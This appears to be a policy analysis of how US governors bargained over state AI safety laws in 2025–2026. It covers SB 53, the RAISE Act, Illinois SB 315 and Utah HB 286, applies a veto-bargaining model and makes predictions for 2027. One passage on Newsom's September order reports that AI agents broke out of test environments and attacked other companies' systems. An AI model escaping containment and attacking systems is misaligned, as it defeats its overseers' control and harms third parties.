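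By January 2026 Gounardes was less triumphant, telling San Francisco Public Press that he was happy with where the talks had ended but did not consider the matter closed. In May he introduced a bill to require third-party checks on developers' compliance, which would restore in some form the audits he and Bores had dropped before the RAISE Act passed. Smith Moses (2026) lists the bill as referred to committee.

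Hochul's position also seems to have shifted. In September, while announcing the new office's first full-time employee, she said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Edwards (2026) notes in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* that California had again moved first. In November she vetoed the bill on accuracy warnings, but days later she signed a ban on toys with AI chatbots and said AI regulation would be a key topic of her next annual address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

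## Does the pattern hold in other states?

Newsom and Hochul both wanted lighter laws than their legislatures passed, so California and New York can't show what happens under a different kind of governor. If the bargaining model is right, a governor who accepts strict rules should leave legislators free to write what they want, and one who dislikes regulation should block even a mild bill. Illinois is close to the first case and Virginia to the second. In Connecticut and Colorado, governors relied on warnings and reservations instead of vetoes, and in Utah the pressure came from the White House.

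### Illinois adds an audit

Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Most of it follows the California and New York laws, including the $500 million revenue test, the published safety frameworks and the incident reports. The 72-hour reporting deadline and the maximum fines, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, match New York's.

Illinois's law requires an independent auditor to check every year whether a large developer has complied with its own framework, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The governor's office said this made Illinois the first state to require regular outside safety audits, Perez reported for the news site MeriTalk. Dougherty wrote that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found that the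 audit requirement did not make it into the final version of either earlier law.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditor judges only whether the company kept its promises, not whether those promises would make a model safe. Some published frameworks are too vague for an auditor to check. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its whole framework and still release something risky. SB 315 therefore goes further than the New York law but falls well short of SB 1047 and its release ban.

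The audits also start late. Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin in 2028.

### Sixteen days in May

The Senate's president filed SB 315 in January 2025 as a placeholder titled "BUSINESS-TECH". It then sat untouched for about a year, according to LegiScan. Mary Edly-Allen, a Democratic senator, filed the first amendment on May 11, 2026, and the House passed the finished bill on May 27.

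The companies had disagreed over other Illinois bills only weeks earlier. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have shielded developers that published a safety plan from liability for a catastrophe unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protection would have covered incidents that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people. Anthropic opposed that bill and supported SB 3261, which combined safety plans and incident reports with liability for serious harm to children. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, quoted law professors who thought SB 3444 set a very low bar.

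SB 315 left that dispute aside. It says only that private citizens can't sue under it, and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Both companies then testified for it. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer had told senators in April that the company preferred federal rules but was open to Illinois, California and New York developing matching ones. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", in which states set a common standard that the federal government may later adopt. MultiState also credits a sudden change of heart by "a key voice in the debate", which fits OpenAI, since it had opposed SB 1047.

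Trade groups still objected to the audits. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, argued that private auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards or certification. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress made similar arguments. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which had campaigned against the RAISE Act, said startups without lawyers would face expensive compliance work (Schweikert 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*).

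Kudon's objection about startups is weak for now, because the audit duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. He replied that more companies will cross that threshold as the industry grows. He also argued that Illinois was breaking an understanding that three states would use the same framework in the first year of frontier legislation. This objection is stronger, because a shared framework was the main reason OpenAI gave for supporting state laws.

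The legislature amended the bill but kept the audit requirement. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, complained on May 13 that nothing in the text would stop his next-door neighbor from serving as an auditor. Amendments then specified who could conduct an audit, what it had to include and how auditors should protect trade secrets. Other changes made the bill easier on companies by delaying the audits and ruling out private lawsuits, or more demanding by adding requirements to the safety framework and making large developers pay fees toward the law's administration.

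The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, with only Republicans opposed, and the House passed it 110 to 0. Curran and the House Republican leader both co-sponsored it.

### Did Pritzker's office shape the bill?

Schweikert says Secure AI, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency requested the amendments. The governor's office is not on the list, but the agency is part of the executive branch, which Pritzker heads, and will receive the incident reports. Its requests could have reflected what he wanted, or just what its staff needed to run the system.

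Pritzker made his support public on the evening of the House vote, posting that he looked forward to signing the bill, according to Capitol News Illinois. The text was already final, so the post can't have influenced it. Legislators may have had private assurances, which would explain why leaders of both parties were willing to move so quickly.

The governor's signature is slightly better evidence of his views on the audits than a California governor's would be, because he could have used an amendatory veto to ask legislators to drop them and did not. But the votes were so lopsided that legislators might have overridden him, and he may have accepted a clause he disliked rather than risk that.

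### Three explanations for the stronger law

The simplest explanation is that Pritzker wanted more regulation than Newsom or Hochul did, but the evidence for it is weak. At the signing he said, "We want innovation with security", and criticized Congress and the president for failing to pass a similar law, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). A governor's enthusiasm at a signing doesn't show much about what he wanted beforehand. There is also little sign that the audits divided the three governors. Newsom didn't mention audits when he vetoed SB 1047. New York's sponsors dropped audits from the RAISE Act before it passed, so Hochul never had to take a position on them.

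Illinois's lower override threshold explains even less. An override there takes three-fifths of each chamber, or 71 votes in the House and 36 in the Senate. SB 315 received 110 and 52, enough to meet even a two-thirds threshold of 79 and 40. The lower threshold matters only when support falls between three-fifths and two-thirds, as it did for SB 1047 in the California Assembly. Pritzker also gave no sign of wanting to veto SB 315.

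The earlier laws in California and New York explain much more. Legislators could copy definitions, deadlines and penalties that two governors had already signed. Large developers were already complying with California's law, so most of SB 315 would cost them little. With the rest of the bill settled, advocates could concentrate on one addition. MultiState notes that the AI safety community had seemed ready to take a year off from big political fights when the Illinois bill appeared.

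The bargaining model explains why a third law might go a little further even without an unusually strict governor. If having no law counts as 0, the governor in the worked example whose ideal point is 0.45 accepts anything up to 0.9. If companies already follow California's rules everywhere, the effective status quo might be 0.4, and the limit falls to 0.5. The governor then has less reason to accept a very strict bill but will still sign one that goes slightly beyond California's. SB 315 looks like that kind of bill, so a governor with moderate views could have signed it.

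Supporters may also have limited themselves to what they thought could pass. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that the bill built on approaches lawmakers considered "politically achievable". If supporters trimmed the bill in advance, Pritzker's signature doesn't show how much more he would have accepted.

Timing complicates all three explanations. Legislators voted on SB 315 in 2026, after Anthropic said its Mythos model was too powerful to release publicly. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, cited Mythos and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility. Newsom and Hochul negotiated their laws in 2025 and might have agreed to audits if they had negotiated a year later.

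### Virginia's governor rejects the whole approach

The next three cases, from Virginia, Connecticut and Colorado, are bills that regulate *high-risk uses* of AI, such as deciding who gets a job, a loan or medical care, rather than frontier AI models. A simple program that ranks job applicants could fall under them, while a powerful general-purpose model might not. The bills show how governors bargain over AI, but they affect far more local businesses than frontier AI bills do, including banks, hospitals and employers that only buy AI systems, so opposition within the state is likely to be broader.

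Virginia's HB 2094 would have required developers to disclose the risks and limits of high-risk systems and to try to prevent discrimination. Companies using those systems would have had to have a risk management plan or follow a recognized industry framework, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Democratic legislature narrowly passed the bill on February 20, 2025. Glenn Youngkin, the Republican governor, vetoed it on March 24, hours before his deadline, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

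Youngkin argued that the bill would create a "burdensome" framework and hold back innovation, especially at startups and small firms. He put the compliance cost at nearly $30 million, according to National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025). He also said that a rigid framework could not keep up with a fast-changing industry, and pointed to steps Virginia had already taken to use AI responsibly in state government. Those steps are a partial answer at best, since rules for state agencies don't govern a bank's lending software.

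Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 even though, according to the law firm Davis Polk, observers viewed it as friendlier to business than the Colorado act. If small companies were his main concern, he could have returned the bill with an exemption for them. His outright veto suggests he preferred the status quo to any similar bill, like the governor at 0 in the model.

Under the model, legislators who face such a governor and cannot override a veto would not pass a bill. Virginia's legislators passed one even though their margins were too narrow for an override. They may have misread Youngkin, or they may have wanted a veto. Blame-game vetoes are most likely when different parties control the legislature and the governorship and an election is near. Both were true in Virginia, where voters would elect a new governor and House of Delegates that November. But a technical bill about automated decisions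 is an odd choice for embarrassing a governor, especially one who couldn't run for a second consecutive term.

### Connecticut's governor stops a bill without vetoing it

In Connecticut, the threat of a veto was enough to stop SB 2, a broad bill on high-risk AI by Democratic Senator James Maroney, in 2024. The Senate passed it 24 to 12, but Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, made clear that he would veto it, and House leaders never called a vote. Lamont thought it was too early for Connecticut to act largely on its own and worried about driving innovation elsewhere.

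In 2025 Maroney introduced a softened version of his bill, which the Senate passed 32 to 4. Lamont still had reservations, and the House again didn't vote on it. Democrats held 102 of the 151 House seats and 25 of the 36 Senate seats, barely enough to override a veto without Republican votes. Their leaders chose not to challenge Lamont, much as California's leaders have avoided challenging their governors for decades.

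Lamont's opposition probably decided the outcome in both years, but it would not appear in a count of vetoes. Connecticut fits the full-information model better than California does, because House legislators knew what the governor would do and did not pass the bills. The Senate's votes look more like a way to keep pressure on him. The eight extra votes in 2025 may show that the concessions won over senators, though they did not win over Lamont.

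The two sides took three sessions to reach agreement, settling on narrower legislation in 2026. IAPP listed Connecticut with Illinois and New York as states where notable AI and privacy bills had passed that year. The measures Lamont supported covered more specific subjects, such as chatbots and automated hiring tools, and left out SB 2's general duty to prevent discrimination. The haggling model predicts this order of events, though here a veto threat took the place of a veto.

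### Colorado's governor signs first and bargains later

Colorado's SB 24-205 required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but attached a letter describing his reservations and urging legislators to revise the law before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

This resembles a New York chapter amendment, but without a prior agreement. Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators had accepted her changes, whereas Polis signed while his were still a request. After he signed, the strict law would stand unless legislators changed it, so its supporters didn't need to pass anything to keep it. Legislators tried to revise it in the 2025 regular session and failed. In a special session that August, they settled for postponing it to June 30, 2026.

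Colorado legislators replaced the state's AI act with a narrower law in May 2026, before the act's postponed start date. The main duties of the original act, which Governor Polis signed in 2024, therefore never applied to anyone. The new law drops the general duty of care and instead requires notices to people affected by automated decisions and a chance for human review. It takes effect in January 2027.

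Polis's letter was only one influence on these changes. He had no formal power to force a revision, legislators had their own doubts about the act, and businesses lobbied hard against it. The letter gave opponents a public statement from the governor that the law was unfinished. A veto threat before passage might have achieved the same result sooner. Polis opened the 2026 session with a veto threat, which gave legislators negotiating the replacement reason to take his views seriously.

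### Why governors resist bills from their own party

Lamont, Polis, Newsom and Hochul all opposed or weakened AI bills that Democratic legislators had passed or were ready to pass. One likely reason is that governors and legislators answer to different voters. Many legislators represent safe districts and worry mainly about their own party's supporters, while a governor has to win statewide and usually gets the blame when the state's economy does badly.

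Electoral pressure doesn't always favor weaker rules, though. The RAISE Act, for example, was popular in New York. A governor may therefore do best by signing an AI safety law and quietly weakening it, since most voters will notice the signature without comparing the drafts. Hochul's handling of the act fits this pattern, as does Newsom's signing of SB 53 after vetoing its predecessor.

Employers can also threaten to move or invest elsewhere. Youngkin's warning about startups was an argument of this type, and Lamont made a similar one. The threat is more believable against a high-risk law, which raises costs for businesses operating in the state, than against a frontier law. A developer can't escape Illinois's audits by moving to Texas, because the law also applies to companies based outside Illinois. It would have to stop offering its models in Illinois, which would be much more expensive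 than moving.

But a governor still risks losing tax revenue if the companies are based in the state. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, where their employees and investors pay taxes, and none is based in Illinois. This may explain Pritzker's willingness better than any difference in his views on AI risk, which is a reason to be careful about treating Illinois as proof that other governors could choose to be bolder. However, New York has no leading frontier developer's headquarters either, and Hochul still wanted a lighter bill.

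The effect of governors' national ambitions is harder to assess. Commentators have named Newsom, Pritzker and Youngkin as possible presidential candidates, and the three made quite different choices. Ambition might lead a Democrat to avoid offending technology donors or to seek credit for standing up to the industry, so it doesn't help much in predicting whether a governor will sign or veto a bill. It may have more effect on the kind of argument governors make, such as Newsom's description of SB 53 as a template for the nation.

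### The federal order against state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, to discourage states from regulating AI. The order, which criticized Colorado's act by name, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for Congress to pass a national framework that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

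An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Congress can override one by passing a law, and courts can strike down a state law that conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. In practice, the order makes signing a bill riskier, because the state could be sued or lose funding. In the model's terms, this makes the status quo more attractive to a governor who was already unsure.

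It doesn't seem to have stopped Democratic governors. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Schweikert reported that Illinois legislators said they went ahead because the federal government had not acted. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president were captive to "special interests", according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. A dispute with Trump may even give a Democratic governor with a Democratic electorate a reason to sign.

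A Republican governor faces the opposite pressure. Nine months before the order, Frankfurt Kurnit saw Youngkin's veto as consistent with the federal administration's stance. That doesn't show that the administration influenced him, because his business background and his party's general view of regulation would also have favored a veto.

### Did the White House stop Utah's bill?

Utah offers a better test, because its Republican governor, Spencer Cox, had defended the right of states to regulate AI. Representative Doug Fiefia, also a Republican, sponsored HB 286 in the 2026 session. Unlike the Virginia, Connecticut and Colorado bills, it targeted frontier developers. It would have required them to publish plans for public safety and for protecting children, and it would have protected whistleblowers.

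In February the White House sent a Republican leader in the Utah Senate a short memo that categorically opposed the bill and called it "unfixable". The bill did not pass before the session ended in March. The American Enterprise Institute's October 2026 list of states with frontier AI laws does not include Utah.

The White House probably helped keep Utah's HB 286 from a final vote. Its memo suggested no changes that would satisfy it, which left legislators no room to negotiate, and few Republican legislators gain by defying a president of their party over an unfamiliar subject. But Utah's session lasts only 45 days, and many bills run out of time without federal opposition. Statements from House or Senate leaders about why they didn't bring the bill to a final vote would be better evidence of the White House's influence than the timing of the memo.

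If the memo stopped the bill, it did so before the bill reached Cox. A president has no formal vote on a state law but can influence the legislators who decide whether it reaches the governor. Utah would then be an exception to the idea that the governor is the main obstacle to a frontier bill. Bills can also stall earlier in other states, such as Michigan and Massachusetts, where frontier bills had not become law as of the American Enterprise Institute's October list.

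### Seven states compared

The table covers the main bills discussed so far. The governor's position is a judgment from public statements and actions.

| State and bill | Subject | Governor's position | Override threshold | Party control | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 and SB 53 | Frontier models | Wanted a lighter law | Two-thirds | Democratic trifecta | Veto in 2024, milder law in 2025 |
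| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier models | Wanted California's version | Two-thirds | Democratic trifecta | Signed in 2025, replaced in 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier models | Willing to sign | Three-fifths | Democratic trifecta | Signed in 2026 with yearly audits |
| Utah, HB 286 | Frontier models | Favored a role for states | Two-thirds | Republican trifecta | Did not pass; White House opposed it |
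| Virginia, HB 2094 | High-risk uses | Opposed | Two-thirds | Divided | Veto in 2025 |
| Connecticut, SB 2 | High-risk uses | Threatened a veto, then had reservations | Two-thirds | Democratic trifecta | No House vote in 2024 or 2025; narrower measures in 2026 |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 | High-risk uses | Signed with reservations | Two-thirds | Democratic trifecta | Delayed in 2025, replaced in 2026 |

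The seven cases in the table fit the view that governors shape AI laws, but they can't prove it. They were chosen from bills that attracted attention because something notable happened to them. If a legislator in another state gave up on a frontier AI bill before introducing it because the governor was sure to veto it, the table would not show the governor's influence.

The evidence for some governors' positions also comes partly from the outcomes those positions are supposed to explain. For Pritzker, the evidence of willingness is the signature itself and a post published after the final vote, so using his willingness to explain the signature is close to circular. By contrast, Lamont opposed SB 2 publicly before House leaders dropped it, and Polis wrote his letter two years before the act was replaced.

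The states differ in too many other ways to isolate the governor's effect. Illinois had a different governor from California, but it also had a lower override threshold, no major frontier developer headquartered there, two earlier laws to copy, and the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. Any of these, or a combination, could account for the audits. Virginia differed from Illinois on nearly all of them, and its bill was on another subject.

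The cases are also not independent. New York copied California, Illinois copied both, and Virginia's legislators wrote their bill with Colorado's act in mind. A single decision, such as Newsom's veto of SB 1047, may therefore have influenced several of the cases in the table.

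## What does this predict for the next safety bills?

If the governor of California, New York or Illinois vetoes a strict frontier AI bill in 2027, the state will keep its existing law. In the bargaining model, this makes a strong bill harder to pass, because a governor who would once have preferred a strict law to none may now prefer the existing law. A modest first law can therefore block a stronger one until the governor's view changes, as Newsom's seems to have in the fall of 2026.

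### The worked example with a law already in force

Suppose the state already has a law at 0.5 on the same scale of strictness, where 0 is no law and 1 is the law legislators want. The 0.5 is an invented figure for something like SB 53. Everyone again knows that legislators won't attempt an override. The governor's limit is still 2p − q, but q is now 0.5 instead of 0.

| Governor's ideal point | Bill that passes if the state has no law | Bill that passes if the state has a law at 0.5 |
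|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | None; the law stays at 0.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | None; the law stays at 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

The governor at 0.3 already has a stricter law than they want, so they sign nothing stricter. In a state with no law, the governor at 0.6 signs the full bill, because it is 0.4 away from what they want and having no law is 0.6 away. If the state already has a law at 0.5, that law is only 0.1 away, so the same governor vetoes anything above 0.7.

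Legislators now need a governor at 0.75 or higher to get the full bill, up from 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.75, each 0.1 shift in the governor's view moves the law by 0.2, and a shift in the legislature's view has no effect. If an election moved the legislature's ideal point from 1 to 1.3, a governor at 0.6 would still veto anything above 0.7. With a governor at 0.8, the limit is 1.1, and the legislature decides how strict the law is up to that limit.

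Sponsors can sometimes do better by refusing a modest law. Suppose the current governor is at 0.25 and will sign nothing above 0.5, and the next governor is at 0.6. Sponsors who accept a law at 0.5 are 0.5 short of what they want in the first year and 0.3 short in every later year. Sponsors who hold out are 1 short in the first year but can then pass the full bill, so holding out is better if the second governor serves at least two years. If the second governor is at 0.8, accepting the modest law does not hurt the sponsors, because that governor signs the full bill either way. Sponsors rarely know who the next governor will be, and the example leaves out other benefits of a first law, such as showing the state how developers behave.

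An existing law also makes sponsors bolder, because they lose less from a veto. Suppose legislators think the governor's position is either 0.6 or 0.8. A safe bill at 0.7 leaves them 0.3 short of what they want. The full bill leaves them 0.5 short if it is vetoed and gives them everything they want if it is signed, so it is the better choice when the chance that the governor is at 0.6 is below 60 percent. In a state with no law, either governor would sign the full bill, so in this example vetoes become possible only after the first law.

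### What Newsom did after the September incidents

In early September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on outside checks of AI systems. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for risk, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The bills create a supply of auditors, but frontier developers were not yet required to use one.

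On September 18, Newsom went much further and ordered state agencies to recommend changes in the law by November 16, including outside evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, a "kill switch" and wider incident reporting. Some of these ideas were in the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). By then, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that the technology could kill everyone. Newsom also cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026).

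The reversal is smaller than it looks on one point, since Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 hadn't objected to the shutdown requirement.

The agencies' report came out on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes its main proposals:

- The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check companies against them during training, development and deployment.
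- Companies would report more kinds of safety incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.
- The state could cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Together, these proposals are stricter than SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models, and the 2026 report would also let the state order a shutdown. The report is more cautious about self-improvement, where it would give the state only a standby power to impose a cap. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page that calls for an immediate cap, quotes the report's advice: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately."

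Safety groups praised the report, though much of the published praise comes from a press release by Newsom's office, which Newsroom America reprinted as *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session, an extra sitting of the legislature on a subject the governor chooses.

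Newsom was interested in a special session but didn't call one in November. He said he was "ready to go" but wanted legislative leaders to agree first, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026), an unsigned story on a local site. On December 1 he said he would instead issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for AI laws he thought could pass within months, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), which reprints a CalMatters story. He said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. He still preferred a special session because its laws would take effect sooner. But a new legislature was about to take office and his own term was about to end, so the decision was likely to fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra.

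In the model, a veto doesn't help a governor who wants more than the legislature will pass. Newsom seems to have been in that position by November, at least on timing, so he could only publish recommendations, talk to reporters and give orders to his own agencies.

### What Becerra has promised

Becerra, a Democrat and former California attorney general and US health secretary, takes office in January 2027. His position on AI was unclear during the campaign. On the day of Newsom's September order, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, had committed to firm policies on AI safety, including two requirements Newsom had just called for.

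Becerra was much clearer after the election. He called Newsom's report "a starting point that I will build on" and said he would move quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". He did not list a cap on self-improving AI, although the report did. One omission in one statement is weak evidence, and Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 shows that a governor's public words can be a poor guide to what he will sign. But if Becerra objects to anything in the 2027 bills, it will most likely be the cap.

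The theory of veto threats gives some reason to believe the pledge. A governor who wants a lighter bill does better by sounding reluctant, so one who sounds eager probably is. That reasoning applies to the four things he named, but it is little help in predicting the details, where Hochul made most of her changes to the RAISE Act. It also leaves out the credit politicians get from voters for sounding tough on AI companies.

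Miller and Kuang (2026), in *‘Becerra era:’ Incoming governor promises to play nicely with Democratic Legislature*, report that the governor-elect gives few details but promises to work with legislators from the start, unlike Newsom, who has a last-minute style. If he does, legislators would likely learn his limits while they can still change their bills, and the model would predict fewer vetoes.

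### The bills introduced on December 7

Without waiting for Becerra, legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on December 7, the first day of the new session, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). One would place state evaluators inside large AI companies, and another would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control.

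The most detailed proposal so far is the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27, by Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator from Menlo Park. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the bill would require frontier developers to publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing between safety research and building better models, and independent evaluators would check those figures. The bill would also limit the computing they can use for recursive self-improvement.

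Much of the bill's force would depend on the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, an AI-assisted summary of Becker's press release, says that the office could set computing limits, delay a company's internal use of models that automate AI research, and require a minimum share of computing for reducing risk. The office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

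Giving these powers to the governor's own office should make the bill easier to sign. A governor who doubts that a cap is necessary could sign SB 27 and leave the power unused, which would move the law much less than the text suggests. The bill is also hard to place on the line, because its strictness would depend on who is governor at the time.

Jerry McNerney, the Democratic senator who wrote SB 813, has proposed a bill to set safety standards and require safety evaluations. These are close to the first two items on Becerra's list, so the model predicts an easier path for this bill than for Becker's cap. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The moratorium goes beyond the standby power in Newsom's report and looks like the hardest proposal to get signed.

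Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, is sponsoring Becker's bill and backs several companion bills. White reports that the companion bills would add transparency and reporting duties to SB 53, address developers' liability and ban the sale of sensitive personal data for AI training. The legislature begins work on the bills in earnest on January 4, 2027.

### Four predictions that could fail

The models and the record so far suggest four predictions for 2027. Each needs a result that would count against it, because otherwise almost any outcome could be explained afterward as the result of bargaining.

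| Prediction | What would count against it by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| Strong bills follow a change in the governor's view more than a change in the legislature | A state enacts audits, shutdown powers or computing caps that its governor opposed throughout, or a governor asks for them and the legislature passes something much weaker |
| Bills in states with reluctant governors copy texts that other governors have already signed | A governor who had publicly doubted the need for a state law signs a frontier bill made up mostly of new duties |
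| Vetoes cluster where the governor is new or hard to read | Most vetoes of frontier bills come from governors with at least two years in office who had threatened them in public |
| Overrides happen only in states with a low threshold or a legislature controlled by the other party | A legislature overrides a governor of its own party on an AI bill in a state that requires two-thirds |

Researchers should decide which governors count as reluctant, and which as hard to read, before the bills pass. Otherwise what happens to the bills will influence how they label the governors, which was the problem with the evidence on Pritzker.

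### Do strong bills follow the governor?

The best evidence for the first prediction is SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Newsom signed in September 2026 (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). In 2025 he had vetoed SB 7, another bill on automated decisions at work. SB 947 bars employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, and if they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate its output (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026).

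California held no legislative election between the two bills, so the change in outcome probably came from the governor's side. Unions had pushed hard in between. In February the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, joined other labor leaders in pledging not to support a Newsom presidential campaign in 2028 if he didn't protect workers from AI. CalMatters reported that his 2025 veto was one of their reasons. But the two bills were not identical, and differences in the text may explain part of the change.

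The fall of 2026 is less helpful, because the governor and the legislature shifted at the same time. In October, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) described a hearing where legislators questioned AI executives and pressed for tougher rules. The same incidents had alarmed both sides, so we can't tell which side's change would have been enough alone.

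The stalled special session counts against the prediction. If Newsom was as ready as he said, he wasn't the obstacle, yet the legislature still passed nothing in November. Timing may explain that, since many members were about to leave and the report was days old. Even so, a governor's willingness to sign a bill removes only one barrier to passing it.

The worked example predicts that when a governor is willing to sign a strong bill, legislators determine how strong the law can be. If Becerra is at 0.8 and California still has a weak law at the end of 2027, the cause will probably be the legislature itself or the concessions companies can win there.

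### Will reluctant states copy?

New York is the main evidence for the second prediction, since Hochul got most of the lighter law she wanted by copying SB 53.

States with willing governors also copy other states' laws. Illinois took most of SB 315 from California and New York under a governor who showed no reluctance, so copying could simply be the easiest way to write a bill. If reluctance matters, states with reluctant governors should add less to what they copy than states with willing ones. New York and Illinois fit this pattern, but they are only two states.

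Copying another state's law also doesn't guarantee that a governor will sign the bill. Virginia's legislators modeled their bill on Colorado's, and Youngkin vetoed it. The prediction therefore covers only what frontier laws in reluctant states will look like if they pass, not how many will pass.

In 2027, a reluctant governor can choose among three signed laws, and will probably prefer the California or New York version to the Illinois one, which requires yearly audits. States with reluctant governors probably won't adopt computing caps until a governor elsewhere has signed one. If California enacts Becker's bill in the fall of 2027, other states could copy it in 2028 at the earliest.

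### Will new governors veto more?

This prediction is the weakest of the four. In theory, uncertainty about a governor's limits should produce more vetoes, but McCarty's honeymoon effect should produce fewer.

Governors' records are just as mixed, and Klarner and Karch found no effect of time in office. Governors who had served in the state legislature did issue somewhat fewer vetoes. Becerra spent two years in the California Assembly in the early 1990s, but that is a weak basis for predicting what one person would do.

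Uncertainty about a governor's position is a more promising explanation for vetoes than the governor being new to office. Newsom had been governor for more than five years when he vetoed SB 1047, and legislators still didn't know what he would do with it. In September 2026, Becerra looked like a similar risk. By November he had said enough that a veto of a standards bill would surprise people, although a veto of the cap would not.

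Gilmour's work on presidents is the main evidence against the prediction, since observers had foreseen most of the vetoes he studied. If governors behave the same way, vetoes in 2027 will come mostly from governors whose opposition is well known, and sponsors will be using the bills to make a political point.

Thirty-six states elected governors in November 2026, so there will be new governors to observe, but there may be too few vetoes to draw conclusions from. Governors have vetoed only one of the four main frontier bills, and if they veto two or three more in 2027, any pattern could easily be due to chance.

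### Will overrides stay rare?

The fourth prediction is the safest and the least informative. California's legislature hasn't overridden a veto since 1980, so almost any theory would predict that it won't in 2027. Only an override in a state like California or New York would be very informative, because it would be strong evidence against the idea that party loyalty and custom protect governors.

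Alarm about AI might lead legislators to override a veto. The lopsided margins for Illinois's SB 315 and New York's bill on accuracy warnings suggest the votes might exist, but New York's legislators did not override Hochul's veto of the accuracy bill.

Kentucky and Kansas fit this prediction, but it should be checked against the other seven states where MultiState found recent overrides before anyone relies on it.

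### Ballot initiatives

A governor can't veto a law that voters pass themselves. In California, supporters can put a statute on the ballot by collecting signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and it becomes law if a majority of voters approve it. Colorado and Utah also allow initiatives. New York, Virginia and Connecticut have no such process, and the one in Illinois is too narrow for an AI law.

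An initiative can affect which bills a governor signs even if it never reaches the ballot, because the threat of one means a veto could lead to a stricter law. The governor at 0.3 in the earlier example, whose state has a law at 0.5, signs nothing stricter than that law. If supporters threaten an initiative at 0.9 and everyone thinks it has an even chance of becoming law, vetoing a compromise bill leaves the law either 0.2 or 0.6 away from what the governor wants, an average of 0.4. The governor will now sign anything up to 0.7, since that is also 0.4 away.

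Carrying out the threat of a ballot initiative would be slow and expensive. California initiatives normally appear on the November ballot in even-numbered years, so supporters who start in 2027 would have to wait until November 2028. Wealthy companies can campaign against a measure or write a rival one. The legislature also can't amend a voter-approved statute without the voters' approval, unless the measure allows it. That is a serious defect in an AI law, because a computing threshold can be out of date within a year or two.

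California's legislature can itself bypass the governor by putting a constitutional amendment on the ballot, which takes a two-thirds vote of each chamber. An override takes the same vote, so SB 1047 would have fallen short in the Assembly by this route too. The advantage is political, since members would be asking voters to decide instead of defeating their own governor. But detailed rules on AI models fit badly in a constitution.

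### Executive orders and lawsuits

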